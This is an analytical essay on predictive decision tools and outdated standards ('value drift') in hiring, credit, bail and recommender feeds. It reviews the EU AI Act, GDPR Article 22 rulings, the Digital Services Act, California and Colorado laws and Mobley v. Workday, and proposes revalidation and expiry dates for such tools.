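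They grant that prediction has attractions, since written rules are often crude, institutions seldom test whether the rules achieve their purpose, and human judgment is costly and inconsistent. But they raise seven objections to prediction. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, the target may differ from the goal, and the training data may not resemble the cases at hand. Social outcomes are hard to predict. Errors fall unevenly across groups, proper appeals use up the time that automation saved, and people change their behaviour to suit the score.

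One example is a college that correctly predicts a student will drop out. If she is leaving because she plans to move to another city, extra help with her studies won't keep her. Another is the Public Safety Assessment, a score for defendants awaiting trial, which drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so the thresholds lead courts to detain too many people. A third is a tool for predicting sepsis in hospital patients. Its maker claimed that, given a random patient who developed sepsis and a random patient who didn't, the tool would rank the first higher 76% to 83% of the time. A later study found that it did so 63% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%.

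Wang and colleagues searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight in detail, including the health algorithm that predicted cost instead of need. They report concrete or partial evidence for all seven objections in all eight cases. They stop short of a ban, but conclude that developers should have to justify a system before anyone uses it, so that critics don't have to prove harm afterwards. They have little objection to a travel agency predicting who wants a holiday, but they ask for more justification when a public body decides, when people can't go elsewhere, or when the decision imposes a burden such as detention.

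A tool's flaws are a reason to abandon it only if the replacement is better, and the evidence does not compare these tools with the alternatives. Much of the evidence is also incomplete, which Wang and colleagues attribute to companies' secrecy, and they chose the eight cases for their importance, not at random. Recruiters and judges also have goals that are hard to measure and try to foresee events that are hard to predict. In bail cases, Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

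Wang and colleagues suggest several replacements for trained models, including simple written categories and partial lotteries, which choose at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. These can drift too, because a minimum standard can stay in use after the reason for it no longer applies. But anyone can read a written standard and object that it is out of date, which is much harder with a trained model. Wang and colleagues accept that lotteries may not suit decisions such as bail, where equal treatment matters more.

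People who would allow predictions only as advice can argue that a recruiter can notice a fact that isn't in the file and apply the firm's current standard. If Goodman is right about hard choices, the recruiter can also make a commitment that no machine can make for her. *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) sets a demanding test for such advice. The adviser's justification must convince the recipient but remain provisional, and the adviser must actively seek as many and as varied counterarguments as possible. A risk score with hidden assumptions fails this test even if a judge makes the final decision.

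Most advice in actual use falls well short of that. Judges in Kentucky changed their decisions after a recommendation appeared, even when it gave them almost no new information, and doctors did little to correct the health algorithm's scores. So a rule that only adds a person at the end of the process may change few outcomes.

The case for allowing prediction under conditions is that tools differ and people can inspect and replace a written target more easily than they can change thousands of minds. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, propose that developers answer and document questions about whether a tool predicts what it is supposed to and whether the task suits prediction. Wang and colleagues doubt that testing and appeals are enough. A lender must wait years to learn whether a loan was a mistake,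 and a serious appeal requires an explanation, access to the data and staff to review the case.

In the Dutch welfare scandal, an algorithm wrongly flagged 30,000 parents for fraud, often because of incorrect data, and they had no effective way to appeal. The government eventually resigned. The scandal supports abolishing the tool as strongly as it supports requiring appeals. Proper appeals are expensive, but the expense matters less for bail than for minor decisions, because a state that can't afford to hear a defendant's objections has little justification for detaining him based on an algorithm's score.

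### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, mostly takes the conditional approach. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, education, credit, law enforcement and the courts. The duties for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them days before that date. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

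Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives standards bodies time to specify how companies can comply. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes largely cosmetic and says the EU has only gained time. She argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone worried about value drift could instead object that several of its requirements address the wrong thing.

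Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to design them so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or override the output. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must assign oversight to competent people with training and authority. The Omnibus relaxed a general duty about staff knowledge of AI, but Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that the stricter rule for high-risk systems remains.

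Under Article 15, if a system continues to learn after its release, the provider must reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This could cover a hiring tool that keeps learning from the people it helped to select, but it would not cover lag in a tool whose parameters never change, because such a tool has no feedback loop.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data about a system's performance throughout its life, to check whether it still complies with the act. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that providers no longer have to follow an official template for their monitoring plans. Whether monitoring helps against drift depends on what the provider measures. For example, a vendor whose tool still predicts managers' marks well could report good performance even if the firm using it has stopped caring about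 the speed that earned many of those marks.

Article 10 may help more with the proxy gap, because it requires providers to examine their assumptions about what the training data are supposed to measure and represent. If a vendor writes "we assume that the year-end mark measures helpfulness", the firm can test that claim. But the act does not require anyone to ask the firm each year whether it still means the same thing by "helpfulness".

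The treatment of older systems is a larger weakness. Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system already on the market before the duties apply will fall under them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply in any case. A private firm could therefore keep using a tool from 2026 for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, provided nobody redesigns it, and lag grows fastest in tools that are not redesigned. The exemption could also discourage a vendor from making a major update that would bring the tool closer to its customers' present values.

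Some of the act's prohibitions already apply, including a ban on manipulative techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. That ban might cover a recommender designed to deceive people into wanting different things. It less clearly covers one that learned to shift tastes gradually because doing so raised engagement. The ban covers effects as well as aims, but the technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive.

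### Automated decisions and the GDPR

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions made by a machine alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may make such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

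The word "alone" leaves a loophole, since a company can add an employee who approves whatever the machine produces. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed it in December 2023, in a case about Schufa, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after Schufa gave her a poor score. Schufa argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor's score could count as the decision when a recruiter reads the first twenty applications and rejects the other 380 unread, depending on the facts.

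The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already found in April 2023 that Uber's decisions to block several drivers' accounts were automated, because the staff's review of the cases was little more than a formality.

An Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result. A complex formula would not be enough, but a description of how different data would have changed the result might be. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator would have to weigh that claim against her right to the information.

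An explanation of this kind could expose lag. If the hiring firm told an applicant that she would have scored higher with more calls an hour, she could reply that its own advertisement asks for people who stay on the line. But she would have to request the explanation, know that the standard had changed and be willing to argue with a firm she wanted to work for. The GDPR also requires companies to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. That rule helps with a wrong exam grade but not much with an old mark, which may accurately record what a manager thought at the time.

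In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to let companies automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The Digital Omnibus on AI did not make this change. It amended the AI Act and two other regulations but not the GDPR, according to its full title in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

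### Feeds and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act covers the feeds most people think of as recommenders. Article 27 requires online platforms to state in plain language the main criteria behind their recommendations and why some count for more than others. If users can choose between several rankings, the choice must be easy to reach. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. These platforms must also assess each year whether their services, including their recommenders, create serious risks, such as risks to fundamental rights, elections and mental health. They must also pay for an independent audit.

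A feed without profiling doesn't model a person's tastes, so it can't base recommendations on her old ones. But it may not serve her values either. In Meta's experiments during the 2020 election, the chronological feed showed people more content from untrustworthy sources. Disclosure reveals the gap between a platform's proxy and its users' values but doesn't close it, because a platform can explain its criteria honestly and still optimise for clicks.

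Enforcement of the act has begun. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make it easier for Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram to choose a feed without profiling, and to stop the apps from switching back to the profiled one. Meta said it would appeal. The Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not the ranking of posts. In February 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the act, citing its endless scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations. TikTok can respond before any final decision.

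The Dutch order matters for value drift because it concerns an app that turns profiling back on whenever the user closes it. If a user turned profiling off after thinking about it, the app replaces her considered preference with the company's default.

### California and Colorado

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions, so states have written their own. California has several sets of rules, including Civil Rights Council regulations that have applied the state's employment discrimination law to automated tools since October 2025. Employers must keep the related records for four years, which could help an investigator compare a tool's recommendations over time.

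The state's privacy agency has rules for businesses that use automated tools to make significant decisions about matters such as jobs, health care, education and loans. From January 2027, these businesses must tell people about the tools, explain on request how a tool reached a decision, and in many cases let people opt out or appeal to a human. The rules apply only if the tool replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses must also review their privacy risk assessments at least every three years, and sooner after a material change.

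In September 2026 California adopted the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The statute's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employee must receive written notice and can request a description of the data about her. The employer may not act on an output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

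Suppose a call centre still uses software from when managers prized speed, and the software recommends dismissing a worker who closes few calls. The reviewer may corroborate the decision with the same data the software used. He checks the call log and confirms that she closes few calls, but the standard behind the recommendation is obsolete. A careful reviewer could call the output misleading, or look at her work and find that her customers never need to ring back. The law permits this wider check but doesn't require it.

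The act also leaves out hiring. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* points out that a 2025 bill with the same name would have covered hiring, evaluations and promotions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reports that he objected to notices about "even the most innocuous tools" and wanted to see first how well the privacy agency's rules worked. Earlier drafts of the 2026 act, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), would have let workers sue for damages and get a copy of their data from the last twelve months, but legislators removed both provisions.

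Enforcement therefore falls mainly to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* adds that employees may try to bring claims under another California statute, and that the new law doesn't define "primarily relies", a term courts will probably have to define. This uncertainty is harder to exploit because, in a civil action over the duty to corroborate, an employer shown to have used an automated system for the decision has to prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

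Colorado has moved away from regular review. Its 2024 AI act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to run risk-management programmes, assess each system's impact and check every year that it was not causing discrimination. In May 2026, weeks before the act was due to take effect, the state replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It instead provides for notices, explanations after an unfavourable decision, a right to correct data and "meaningful human review" (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). It covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions, including hiring, promotion and pay (Proskauer, 2026).

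Colorado's replacement for its AI Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it. Because the new law applies when a tool materially influences a decision, a company can't avoid it by adding a person who approves the result. But the law now relies mostly on individuals to notice problems. An applicant can correct a mistake in her employment history but has no comparable right to correct the standard the tool uses to judge that history. The yearly review required by the repealed act would have looked only for discrimination, but it would have made someone re-examine the tool even if nobody had complained.

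### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through companies that use Workday's software, and every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:30 in the morning. He sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its screening tools disadvantaged applicants because of race, age and disability. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* reports that in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be acting as an agent of the employers.

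In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss most of the amended complaint, including a claim about proxies. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs object to signals such as gaps in employment, which may count against people who were ill. An employer might treat such a gap as a sign of unreliability when the cause was illness.

The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate. Workday denies that they do and says that its software evaluates only job qualifications and that its customers make the decisions. More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request to represent further groups, which could include millions of applicants.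 Workday argued that the disputed features came from two companies, were trained on different data and work differently for each customer.

Even a complete victory for Mobley would address only some value drift. His main claims concern disparate impact, which occurs when a practice harms a protected group more than others without good reason, whether or not anyone intended it. Older applicants might have a claim if the hiring firm's outdated preference for speed screened them out at a higher rate, but discrimination law would not help patient applicants if they were screened out equally across every age, race and sex.

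The case also weakens one argument for treating hiring tools leniently. Wang and colleagues suggest that hiring needs less justification than bail because an applicant can try other employers with different criteria. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. If many of them used similar settings, an applicant rejected by one could expect to be rejected by the others. Workday's argument that each customer configures the tools differently therefore matters to the ethics of the system as well as to the lawsuit.

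The table separates the rules that apply now from those that don't, and shows what courts and regulators have done with them.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Enforcement | Drift it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Not yet possible | Feedback loops, and some faults in the target |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies; Commission proposed new wording in 2025 | Rulings on credit scores and drivers' accounts | Old standards, if a person contests a decision |
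| Digital Services Act, recommender rules | Apply | Dutch order against Meta; preliminary view on TikTok | Proxy gaps in feeds |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | Main duties start in January 2027 | Not yet possible for those duties | Old standards, if a person appeals |
| California SB 947 | Starts in July 2027 | Not yet possible | Old standards for dismissal, if the reviewer looks beyond the tool's data |
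| Colorado SB 26-189 | Due to start in January 2027 | Not yet possible | Wrong data, and old standards if human review is thorough |
| US discrimination law | Applies | Mobley still undecided | Drift that harms a protected group more |

### What a human reviewer can miss

Most of these laws rely on a person to catch a bad recommendation. A reviewer can counter value drift by applying present values to a decision that the model bases on old ones, but only if she has time, information and a reason to disagree.

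The simplest problem with human review is time. Spending three minutes on each of 400 applications takes 20 hours. If the firm pays for those hours, it loses most of what the tool saved, and Wang and colleagues make a similar argument about appeals. If the firm doesn't pay for them, the reviewer will look at the score and little else, even if the rules require her to be competent and have authority.

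The AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. That awareness won't change the behaviour of a reviewer who follows the score to protect herself from blame, as Albright's judges may have done.

A reviewer may also have absorbed the tool's standard, like the recruiter who came to value fluency. Even a reviewer with up-to-date values sees one case at a time, and may find each of fifty rejections defensible without noticing that the firm is turning away almost everyone with experience of caring for others.

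In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies can make a faulty tool look safe. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using the tool at all, and produce evidence that any human oversight works before relying on that oversight.

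The firm could make a reviewer more useful by asking her to judge some applications before she sees the scores, and to record her reasons when she disagrees with them. It could then search hundreds of her overrides for anything the target leaves out.

### Appeals, revalidation and expiry dates

A rejected applicant has the best reason to look for a mistake, and an appeal lets her report it. She may know that illness caused her employment gap, or that her score contradicts the firm's advertisement. But the number of appeals is a poor measure of drift. Suppose the tool rejects 380 applicants, 38 of whom would have reached the interview under the firm's present standard. If 5% of rejected applicants appeal, and the wrongly rejected are no more likely to appeal than the rest, the firm will hear from about two of the 38. It can correct those two decisions, but it would struggle to recognise a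 pattern.

If the firm instead rereads 100 randomly chosen rejected applications, it should find about ten mistakes, enough to suggest that something is wrong with the tool, including for people who never complained. This is the advantage of revalidation, a duty to retest a tool after it goes into use, for example through the yearly comparison with fresh judgments described earlier.

Several laws already require periodic reviews, but for other purposes. Since 2023, New York City has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The test compares how often the tool selects or favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups. A tool could pass every year while ranking people by a standard that the employer had abandoned. The yearly risk reports under the Digital Services Act and the privacy assessments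 that California requires every three years also cover particular harms. None of these rules requires an employer to check whether the tool's target still represents what the employer wants.

A legislature could add that question at modest cost by requiring an institution to write down what the target stands for and whose values it is meant to reflect, collect fresh judgments on a sample of cases, and set in advance the level of agreement below which it will withdraw the tool. The 27 questions that Wang and colleagues want developers to answer before using a predictive tool could be asked again at each review.

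A tool's authorisation should expire unless the firm completes these reviews and renews it. Under an ordinary duty to revalidate, a firm that forgets the review keeps using the tool until somebody notices. An expiry date makes the people who want to keep the tool responsible for acting, much as Wang and colleagues would place the burden of proof on those who introduce one.

The AI Act contains a limited version of this idea. When an outside body certifies a high-risk system, the certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and the provider needs a new assessment to extend it. But most providers of systems for hiring, education, credit and the courts will assess their own products, so they will have no outside certificate that expires.

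The right interval between tests depends on how fast values change. In the earlier example, reviewers' agreement with the hiring tool fell from 84% to 76% in two years, or about 4 points a year. At that rate it would reach the firm's 75% minimum after two and a quarter years, so a three-year authorisation would let the tool run below that minimum for nine months. A one-year authorisation would require three tests in the same period. A fixed interval also suits gradual change better than sudden change. A firm that announces a new standard in March shouldn't wait until December to retest, so a sensible rule would require an early review after some events, such as a new job description or a change in the law.

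Expiry has drawbacks. A small charity that can't afford the tests may go back to a hurried reading of every application, which could be worse for applicants than a slightly outdated tool. Renewal can also become a formality, especially if the vendor designs the test and the manager who bought the tool signs the form. An independent reviewer, a published result and a tested fallback would reduce this risk. The fallback matters because a deadline is hard to enforce when nobody knows how to decide without the tool.
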